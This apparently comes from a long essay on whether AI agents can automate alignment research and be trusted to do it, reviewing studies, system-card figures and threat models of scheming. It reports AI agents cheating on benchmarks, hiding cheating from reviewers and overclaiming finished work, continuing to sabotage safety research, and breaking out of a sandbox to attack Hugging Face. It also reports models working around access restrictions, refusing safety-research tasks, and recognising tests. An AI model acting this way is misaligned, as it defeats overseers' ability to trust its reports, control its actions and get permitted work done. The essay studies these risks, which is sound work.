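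The second check was an automated audit like those Leike describes, using a tool called Petri. Each conversation lasted up to five turns, and an AI judge rated the model's worst behavior from 1 to 10. The researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit, so the audit was the more independent test. The chosen methods made the models safer in almost every audit. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had trained.

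### Where the score misleads

The agents found a general fix only when people had given them several different measures of the failure. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team hadn't worked on, the method closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%. Three more teams, each with a single jailbreak benchmark, had the same problem.

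Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. On deception, the untrained model's audit rating was 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered it to 5.4, and the winning method did no better, at 5.7. On prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with a mid-ranked method and to 2.1 with the winner. The agents may have got all they could out of those benchmarks, or such small models may not be able to become much safer. The researchers audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they couldn't tell.

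The fixes also seem to have made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. The study disqualified any method that clearly damaged general ability, but its check only caught drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the ten results were independent and falls were as likely as rises, all ten would fall only about one time in a thousand. The results weren't fully independent, because the ten runs used only five models, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

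In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Their best acceptable method scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 but failed a check because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods that failed some check, 69 failed that one. The researchers had included this check because they anticipated the shortcut, but nobody can write a check for a shortcut they haven't thought of. Without it, the agents would have delivered a model that looked much safer but was less useful.

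The researchers also confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate a benchmark, or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none won. The true number may be higher, since Claude Opus 4.8 did the final review and might share blind spots with agents running on the same model. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

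### The comparison with human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

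This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the humans had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and could learn from every one. Picking the best of 150 scores also overstates the agents' performance, since some scores are high by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring one would appear about 8 points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both raised the score and passed the check on general ability. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours to pull ahead.

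The researchers acknowledge these problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest. They think people should build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine what the agents find. Cost also favors using agents for the search, since an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips they train on, and eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200. A laboratory with a good benchmark can therefore afford to try far more ideas with agents than with people.

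The researchers compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. But all of the agents had read the same human research, and they mostly stayed close to it. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published technique. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method were both based on training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

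So the agents seem to be good at choosing, combining and tuning known methods. When the researchers required novelty by accepting only methods that an AI judge found surprising, the results were mixed. In the audit, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse. It's harder to say how the agents would do on a problem with no published method to start from.

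### A model that aligns its successor

In most of the study, a strong model trained much weaker ones, but deferral needs a weaker system to help align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this by having Claude Sonnet 5 train a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 from partway through its development. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

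Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best reached 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples, while published training procedures for other models use hundreds of thousands or more.

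This resembles one step in Clymer's chain, in which each AI system aligns a slightly more capable one. It was an easy step, though, because the copy of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training and the gap in ability was tiny. Sonnet 5 was also working directly to improve the audit that then measured its success, while Anthropic's own training had to deal with far more than ten failures. The audit can only count bad behaviour that another AI provokes and recognises. The result makes it more plausible that a model can do routine alignment training on its successor, but it isn't much evidence about a successor that hides its aims.

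The researchers didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks, and they acknowledge that stronger human researchers with more time might have done better. They also worry about speed. Five agents can try 150 methods in two days if each method takes half an hour of training. If a failure showed up only in agents that had been working for three days, the same 150 attempts would take 90 days. Alignment research could then fall behind capability research, even if agents did most of the alignment work.

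The first version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Chen and colleagues first wrote that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", determines whether a fix works. The later version contrasts benchmarks chosen in advance with open-ended human judgement, which is more accurate because fallible humans chose the benchmarks.

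### A weak model that teaches a stronger one

Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, including Leike, gave agents a problem more central to deferral. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* studied weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. The teacher makes mistakes, and the aim is for the student to outperform the teacher instead of copying those mistakes.

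The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered". If w is the weak teacher's accuracy, c is the accuracy the student would reach if it learned from correct answers, and s is the accuracy it reaches with the weak teacher, then

performance gap recovered = (s − w) / (c − w).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers would be right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 75% after training on the teacher's answers has recovered three quarters of the gap.

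The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 of it in five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, which made the teacher and student unnecessary. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and concluded that people should test the agents' ideas on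 completely new data.

When they did so, the best method worked on both mathematics and coding problems. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the student already being fairly good at the task. The researchers then tried another of the successful ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they didn't adapt the idea well enough. Still, an idea that recovers most of the gap in a small model may have no measurable effect in a large one.

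The researchers could calculate the gap only because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman system won't have. This limit would remain even if a method transferred well, and Carlsmith's proposed tests on string theory and forecasting share it.

The agents did better when each began with a different, loosely worded research direction. Otherwise they soon converged on a few approaches. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that choosing those directions was the only meaningful role left for a human, and that the real question is when machines will choose them well. The later experiment with human ideas suggests that Opus 4.8 may not need such help on a problem with a good metric. But people in both studies chose the problem, decided how to measure success and tried to block the shortcuts. Wen and colleagues think designing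 good evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research.

The researchers also report spending much less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. This supports Leike's claim that recognising a good idea is easier than having one, at least while the ideas remain understandable. The researchers expect the ideas to become harder to understand if developers reward agents only for results, so they suggest also training agents to make their work easy to follow.

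### Agents with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research with no score to improve, using what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central question from an unpublished paper, then asked the researchers who wrote it to grade the result. The agents couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

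Some earlier projects sent AI-written papers to conferences instead. In 2025, for example, the company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist to a workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those accepted.

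The shadow evaluation used two questions. One, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about how to tell when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did well on the ten alignment failures, had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and chips for its experiments.

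The authors rejected both papers, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. One grader called the experiments "bizarre", and the other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Their first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But when those ideas ran into trouble, the agents gave up too early. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have shown whether the ideas worked. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for about 42 hours but stopped after five. Both agents left more than half of their money unspent.

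AI reviewers told the agents about many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. If AI can already judge research better than it can do research, developers could train agents on the reviewer's verdicts. Finding out whether it can would require testing the reviewer on good papers too, because both of these papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

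Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to deceive anyone about the results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the lead agent caught the error each time. So these papers failed fairly safely, because readers could see that they were bad.

Two papers are a very small sample. Agents that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and they say this could have influenced the design. However, a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol, on the question about tables of data, had much the same faults. It used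 its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly.

Companies have since improved on the models tested, and the study couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in AI research the company had deliberately limited. The result is therefore poor evidence about what agents will be able to do in a year. It is better evidence that success on scored problems doesn't automatically carry over to other research, since the same model succeeded at one kind and failed at the other. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long AI research projects, similarly describes current agents as closer to "engineering optimizers" than to fully autonomous researchers, though they can choose practical directions within a well-defined task.

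### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI says it has built an automated research intern, but claims only that the intern can handle well-defined tasks. According to Fortune, OpenAI next wants to build an automated researcher that would set its own research questions and need less supervision.

The evidence for the intern comes from OpenAI's own records. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. By this measure, success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. Among the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded, people still intervened in more than half. OpenAI doesn't break down these interventions, which could range from correcting a file name to rescuing a failed project, so the figure doesn't show how much help the agents needed.

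Other numbers measure how much the agents contribute, but not how good they are at research. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Attendance fell at some teams' sessions for helping colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI warns that overall research probably isn't speeding up as much as these measures suggest, because the parts that agents can't do will take up more of people's time. The company also had more computing power than before, which would have allowed more experiments even without the agents.

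An AI intern that mostly builds and repairs things could still be very useful to alignment researchers, who also need code and experiments. The researchers would have to do the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a more capable system.

### A test without a benchmark

The missing experiment would test agents on alignment problems where they have no score but the experimenters have a good way to check the answer. Chen and colleagues and Wen and colleagues gave their agents a score. Kirgis and colleagues didn't, but they used only two questions, and neither required an agent to develop a theory of alignment or judge whether a safety case was sound.

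Experimenters could start with about 20 alignment questions that research teams have answered but whose answers they have not yet published. For example, a team might have discovered a new way that models mislead their users, built a test for it and found a partial remedy. AI agents would receive only a description of the problem and a few transcripts. They would have to decide how to measure the failure, propose a remedy and estimate how likely it is to work on a larger model. The experimenters would then try the agents' remedy on the team's test, which the agents had never seen.

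Human researchers new to the question should get the same time and computing power as the agents, and the same chance to learn from their results. The original team would grade both sets of answers without knowing who wrote which, preferably after an editor had rewritten them all in the same style. If the team accepted 12 of 20 human answers and only 3 of 20 AI answers, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

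A few of the questions should be ones that the original team failed to answer, and the agents should be allowed to report that they failed too. Kirgis and colleagues required their agents to write a paper and gave them no option to report failure, which may have encouraged the agents to present a negative result as a finding. An admitted failure wastes some computing power, but that is better than a convincing wrong answer, which causes the undetected failure that Bowkis and colleagues fear.

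This would be expensive, and companies might not want to share unpublished work. Outside evaluators with access to a company's research could run it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that such evaluators test new alignment techniques using tools like the ones the company's own researchers have.

Purely conceptual questions would be harder to include because there would be no hidden test to run, so the original authors would have to judge the answers instead. They would know their question better than almost anyone, but they could share a mistake with agents that had learned from the same literature. Experimenters could reduce this risk by adding graders who disagree with the authors' general approach and checking whether the agents' arguments persuade both groups.

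Developers would have some reason to let the agents design evaluations as well as train models if the agents matched the humans while inventing their own measures. If the agents did well only when someone else supplied the measure, developers should use them to search for methods and keep people working on what to measure.

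## Whether the AI researchers themselves can be trusted

An AI system that can do good alignment research may not do it when the results matter. Under deferral, people rely on an early AI system to help align its successor. If the early system is scheming, it has a reason to sabotage that work, because a successor that faithfully served people would interfere with the early system's aims.

### Sabotage, withheld work and carelessness

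A scheming AI researcher could distort its results, for instance by designing a test for hidden aims that misses aims like its own. It could also sandbag, meaning hold back its best ideas. Careful review helps against distortion but much less against sandbagging, because even a reviewer who can tell good research from bad can't see ideas the AI never wrote down.

Carlsmith explains why scheming calls for stricter checks than other faults. An AI that only wants approval will tend to reveal that it would cheat if a test offers it more approval for doing so. A schemer could pass up that approval because it wants something it can only get later. Scientists have checked one another's work well in physics and biology, but he points out that these checks rarely faced deliberate sabotage. A schemer could also do excellent work on making AI more capable and poor work on alignment, so its success at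 the first would not show that it was trying at alignment.

Most bad research has more ordinary causes than a hidden aim that outlasts the task. An agent may carelessly misread a result or describe a half-finished experiment as complete. It may also exploit a flaw in the scoring (reward hacking), as some of the automated researchers in Anthropic's experiments did. A wrong safety result caused by any of these faults is just as dangerous as a deliberate one.

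It can be hard to tell from outside whether an AI has sabotaged work or made a mistake. In November 2026 several developers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their machine-learning work, which Anthropic denied. *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that the head of a dating company published a timeline his engineer had compiled from Claude's work logs, Slack messages and the code's history. According to the timeline, staff had told Claude to keep members' preferences about skin tone, but a helper agent labelled the trait as protected, and a later agent deleted the preferences as part of a "fix". The accusation is unproven. The company's head had asked a rival company's model to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which is a leading question, and the timeline fits a mistake passed from one agent to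 the next about as well as it fits sabotage.

### Leike's audits and Greenblatt's projects

Leike and Greenblatt draw opposite conclusions from current models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike treats the fall in bad behaviour during 2025 as evidence that companies can correct their models while expanding reinforcement learning. He relies mainly on automated audits, which he calls very imperfect but the best measure available. He also warns that behaviour is easy to change for better or worse, and that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as capable.

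Some researchers are less worried than Leike. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

Greenblatt disagreed in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He relied mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on very difficult projects that agents carried out unattended for a long time. He found that the agents often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and played down what had gone wrong.

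In one case, several agents had tried to raise a score, and one had done so by blatant cheating. Greenblatt asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. The model included the cheating approach without clearly flagging it, then admitted the cheating as soon as he asked. He also tried requiring agents to state, in a set phrase, that they had completed a checklist before they could stop. Sometimes they output the phrase without completing the checklist.

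A second AI that reviewed the work caught many of these problems, but the first AI's write-up sometimes fooled the reviewer too. Reviewers did better when Greenblatt told them what kind of cheating to look for. His fixes solved roughly 80% of one part of the problem and 50% of another.

Greenblatt calls this behaviour "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects it comes from training that rewards work for looking good when graders can't easily check it, and he doesn't think it reflects a coherent hidden goal. It would still be a serious problem for deferral, because it is worst on the difficult, open-ended work people would hand over. He thinks the most likely result is "Slopolis", his name for a situation where very capable AI systems do poor work that looks good.

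His evidence is one researcher's experience, and he admits that his projects are unusual and that he often can't tell dishonesty from inability. But he gives a good reason why audits might miss the problem. Models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their ability, and that limit rises as models improve. Suppose that models cheat on 40% of tasks near their limit and 2% of easier ones. If 30% of the tasks in a test are near an old model's limit, it will cheat on about 13% of the test. A stronger model for which only 5% of those tasks are hard will cheat on about 4%, even though it is no more honest. But its users will be giving it harder tasks than the test does, so it will cheat more often in use than it did on the test.

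Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the problems he saw would shrink greatly within a year, even on tasks as hard for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones. He expected similar problems to persist where human experts often disagree about the right answer. Leike also thinks such tasks remain unsolved. They disagree more about how well the progress that companies can measure indicates progress on tasks where they can't measure it.

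Greenblatt points out that companies trying to fix overselling will favour training methods whose models behave well for customers. Such a method might produce a model that no longer games its training, or one that still does but behaves well elsewhere. A schemer could be the second kind, so the danger could grow even as customers stopped seeing the problem.

### What the cheating figures measure

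Companies publish many of their measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In one test, Anthropic gives a model coding tasks that it can't complete honestly and counts how often it tries to cheat, both with and without an instruction not to.

| Claude model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
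| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

*I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* and longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* report the results for the Opus models. *Reward Hacking* reports the results for Mythos Preview.

The 45% that Bowkis and colleagues cite for Opus 4.7 is therefore the rate without a warning, on tasks where honest success was impossible. It doesn't show how often the model cheats in ordinary work. Warning the model reduced the rate by nearly three quarters. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, so there may have been as few as 40 attempts in each condition. In that case, the difference between 12.5% and 20% could easily be chance. A warning doesn't always help. On impossible tasks that involved operating a graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0% of the time without a warning and 31.6% with one.

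Bowkis and colleagues' figure of 29% for GPT-5.5 measures how often the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task. A model could cheat and admit it, or claim success without trying to cheat, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which model is more honest.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, does not give a cheating rate for impossible coding tasks, but it reports related results. The model noticed every flaw testers had planted in a set of data-analysis problems, and it was much better than its predecessors at admitting bad or lazy work. Anthropic also used AI to summarise about one and a half million episodes from the model's training, and found a surprising number in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In one, the model guessed the answer to a visual puzzle and then described an analysis it had never done.

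Similar problems remained in November. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's finding that its newest model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in trials with teams of scientists. For example, it overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. An AI with this fault could mistake a small improvement for a solution when doing alignment research.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a test that bears more directly on deferral, and Anthropic published the results when it released Opus 5. The testers started each model partway through a task in which it appeared to have already begun undermining AI safety research, then counted how often it continued. Opus 5 continued in 2 of 1,482 samples, or about 0.1%. The rate was 0.8% for Opus 4.7 and 4.8, 1.7% for Mythos Preview, and 13.6% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only six weeks before Opus 5. In tests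 where the sabotage hadn't already been started for it, Opus 5 never compromised the research.

Opus 5's result is encouraging, but Mythos 5's shows that a newer model can be much worse on this measure than an older one. Anthropic also used Mythos 5 as the judge in Opus 5's automated audit, which might have missed any fault the two models shared. Mythos 5 was useful, though, when Anthropic used it to check a draft of the alignment assessment against internal records. It found that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them.

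A model can also openly hold up safety research by refusing to do it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that Opus 4.7 refused 33% of simulated safety-research tasks, down from 88% for Opus 4.6. Developers can at least see a refusal and try to correct it.

### Agents that exceed their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

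This looks more like an extreme form of reward hacking than a bid for power. But it counts against Clymer's proposal to rely on agents' inability to coordinate as a second layer of defence. Hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for, apparently without needing a long-term plan.

In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI found this before release, but withholding a model from the public doesn't settle whether the company should use it internally, where it would do alignment research.

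Anthropic has found less serious cases among its own models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than incidents it had disclosed earlier from its cybersecurity evaluations.

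Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" when it released Opus 5 in July. By September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had raised the rating to "low" because those earlier incidents had made it less certain. The incidents don't show that Claude has hidden aims, but they surprised Anthropic after its planned assessments had reassured it.

### Models that recognise a test

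If a model detects that people are testing it, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute measured how well models can detect this by showing them pairs of records, one from real use and one that imitated real use. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 picked correctly 72% of the time and Opus 5 95%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

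Opus 5 rarely mentions unprompted that it might be in a test. It did so in 9.8% of the institute's ordinary research tasks and in 2.8% of tasks in which sabotage had already begun. But the institute thinks models may be able to recognise a test and act on it without putting it into words, so it can't be confident that they would behave equally well in real use.

Zvi predicted in an earlier post, *Claude Opus 4.6*, that future Opus models would get better at recognising tests and mention it less. Opus 5 fits the prediction. It recognised the institute's tests better than its predecessors did, and it talked about being tested less in Anthropic's audit, though Anthropic doesn't know why. So developers can't treat a fall in such remarks as evidence that a model is less aware of being tested.

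Researchers can look inside the model for thoughts missing from its visible reasoning. Anthropic has a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions in words. It used the tool while Opus 5 audited expenses, a task in which nobody had mentioned grading. The model noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice and wrote in its visible reasoning that it would note the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced the words "the grader likely won't care". The model's final report counted the receipt twice without mentioning the overlap. The tool's descriptions may be inaccurate, and these came from an early version of the model. Still, they suggest that people who read only a model's visible reasoning can miss something important.

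The evidence on how much awareness of testing changes behaviour is mixed and inconclusive. Leike reported that Opus 4.5 became both less aware of tests and better behaved. But *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 behaved more deceptively when researchers suppressed its internal sense of being tested, though the suppression may also have disturbed other parts of the model.

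Passing an audit is much weaker evidence that a model isn't scheming if a schemer would recognise the audit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people think there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and that a model that isn't scheming passes the audit 95% of the time. If a schemer would pass only 10% of the time, a pass should lower their estimate to about 3%. If a schemer would recognise the audit and pass 90% of the time, a pass should lower it only to about 19%. Running the same audit again would add little, because a schemer would recognise it again.

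### Carlsmith's three hopes

Carlsmith sees three ways to get safe alignment research despite the threat of scheming. The easiest would be for scheming not to arise in the AI systems needed for the work. A schemer needs long-term goals and a good understanding of its situation, and Carlsmith isn't sure that alignment research requires that understanding.

By late 2026 the evidence for this hope was mixed. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company found no long-term strategic deception. But Opus 5 understands its situation well enough to recognise tests, whether or not its work requires that understanding. Greenblatt would worry much more about scheming if models began to reason or store memories in a form that people can't read. He thinks this will probably happen before AI research is fully automated.

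If scheming arises, people might detect it and train it away, and Carlsmith expects AI systems below expert level to help with the detection. He has heard people argue that any AI capable of serious science would start to ask what it really wants and turn against humans. He replies that this view implies strong predictions about what science people can do with AI systems that don't scheme.

Confirming that scheming has gone is harder than finding it. Anthropic could see blackmail in its tests, train against it and watch it disappear. But training against signs of scheming might teach a model to hide them, as happened with the reward-hacking model in Baker and colleagues' study. Developers would need to keep some detection methods out of training and use them afterward to look for scheming.

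The last option is to get good research from an AI that may still be scheming. Carlsmith says this idea should scare people, and that they should first look for another plan, such as slowing down. If they went ahead, they would need checks strong enough to catch sabotage and ways to stop the AI from holding back its best work, and they would have to give it no chance to escape or manipulate people. He would use such an AI only temporarily, to get enough research to rule out scheming in later systems.

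Checking an AI's results without trusting the AI might work for experiments that people can repeat and proofs that they can verify. It is much less promising for conceptual research, where Carlsmith expects the checks to be weaker. An AI that might be scheming could therefore supply some of the evidence in a safety case, but people couldn't rely on its opinion of whether the whole case was sound.

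Developers also have to know which situation they are in. Greenblatt calls the best case "Easyland", where AI systems aren't scheming and training has few other bad effects. In "Lurkville", they are scheming but waiting for an opportunity, and the situation looks just like Easyland until someone catches them. He thinks people could be sure they were in Easyland if AI systems couldn't yet scheme without getting caught.

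### Evidence that would justify trust

Anthropic makes a similar argument about its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that they are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic bases the second claim on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, on how it trained these models, and on its tests of them.

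Anthropic concludes only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from each of these four reasons alone, so "very unlikely" depends on combining them. Combining them is reasonable if they are unlikely to all be wrong together. But a model that recognised when it was being tested could undermine more than one of them, much as one false assumption undermined all ten papers in the earlier example. Anthropic acknowledges that models may be more aware of testing than it believes. The claim about covert ability will also get harder to defend as models improve, and deferral requires models more capable than these. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, even that model is far from able to replace the company's researchers.

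Trusting more capable systems would require tests that they can't recognise as tests. In the UK institute's comparison, a model that couldn't tell real use from an imitation would be right about 50% of the time instead of 95%, so testers can aim for that figure. They should try hard to get the model to spot the difference before they conclude that it can't.

Developers would also need to know how often their audits miss a schemer. One team could secretly train some models to scheme, teach them how audits work, and mix them with ordinary models. Another team would try to pick them out. If the auditors caught all 60 schemers and wrongly flagged few of the ordinary models, developers could be about 95% confident that the auditors miss fewer than 5% of schemers of that kind. A model that came to scheme during ordinary training might hide its scheming differently, so the first team should use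 many training methods.

Overselling needs a separate test, because a model could pass every test for scheming and still give a false picture of its work. Greenblatt's models often admitted a serious fault only when he asked about it. Developers could plant faults in long research projects near the limit of a model's ability, then compare what it reports unasked with what it reports when asked. If it mentioned 30 of 100 faults on its own and 90 when asked, it would have left out at least 60 that it could have reported. A trustworthy researcher would leave out far fewer of the faults it could report.

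People outside the company should run some of these tests, using AI evaluators from more than one developer. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic warned in November that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

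How much evidence people need depends on what they want the AI to do. If an agent only runs experiments that people will repeat, good results on these tests might be enough, because repeating the experiments would expose many of its errors. An agent that decides whether its successor is safe needs a much stronger case, since people may not get to correct a mistake. Developers could first have it judge successors that another team has already studied thoroughly, including some with hidden faults, before they let its judgement count on a new one.

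## Which research to do now and which to leave for later systems

People can't leave all alignment research to later AI systems, because they have to decide whether to trust those systems before relying on them. Supporters of deferral still have to choose what humans should work on this year. For each problem, people can start now with today's knowledge and tools, or wait for better ones and risk starting too late.

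### Ord's reasons to wait and to start early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work does the most to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. His main reason for waiting is that people foresee the distant future less clearly than the near future. Someone might spend a decade on one way of making self-improving AI safe, then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that others would have solved her part anyway. Ord thought that specific research done early could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

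Nearsightedness can also make people wait too long. In 2022 a commenter on Leike's proposal for an alignment MVP guessed that AI would do useful alignment work for five to ten years or more before models became deceptive. The commenter noted that language models at the time didn't even show signs of the prerequisites for deception, such as awareness of how they were trained. Four years later, Claude Opus 5 could usually tell tests from real use. The guess may still prove right, but anyone who put off studying models' awareness of tests until the 2030s would have started too late.

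Ord gives four reasons for doing some kinds of work early. The first is course setting, since a field heading in the wrong direction loses less by turning sooner. The second is self-improvement, because a researcher who learns a skill early has longer to use it. The third is growth. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of work later. The fourth is that some work has to happen in sequence, as a builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least sure of this reason, because the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

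The argument from growth changes if AI does most of the later work. A thousand more people running experiments would add little to the output of a million AI systems doing research. But someone has to judge that output, and people who can do it well would be very scarce. A field that expects to automate its research should therefore train people to review research as well as to produce it.

In 2014, Ord expected roughly human-level AI in 25 to 35 years, based on a survey of experts. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and doing most of the specific research after that. That decade has passed, and in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world if misaligned is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. By his earlier reasoning, much more of the effort should now go into specific research.

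### The exchange under Leike's proposal

A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* who works on alignment said that a significant part of their optimism came from using weak AI systems to improve alignment. They still gave several reasons for people to do alignment research in advance. AI systems might become dangerous before they can solve alignment, or might be worse than people at some parts of the work. People who are good at alignment will know better what to look for in an AI's research. Some later work may be impossible to scale up until earlier work is complete. And if alignment has no solution, finding out early would give people more time to avoid dangerous forms of AI.

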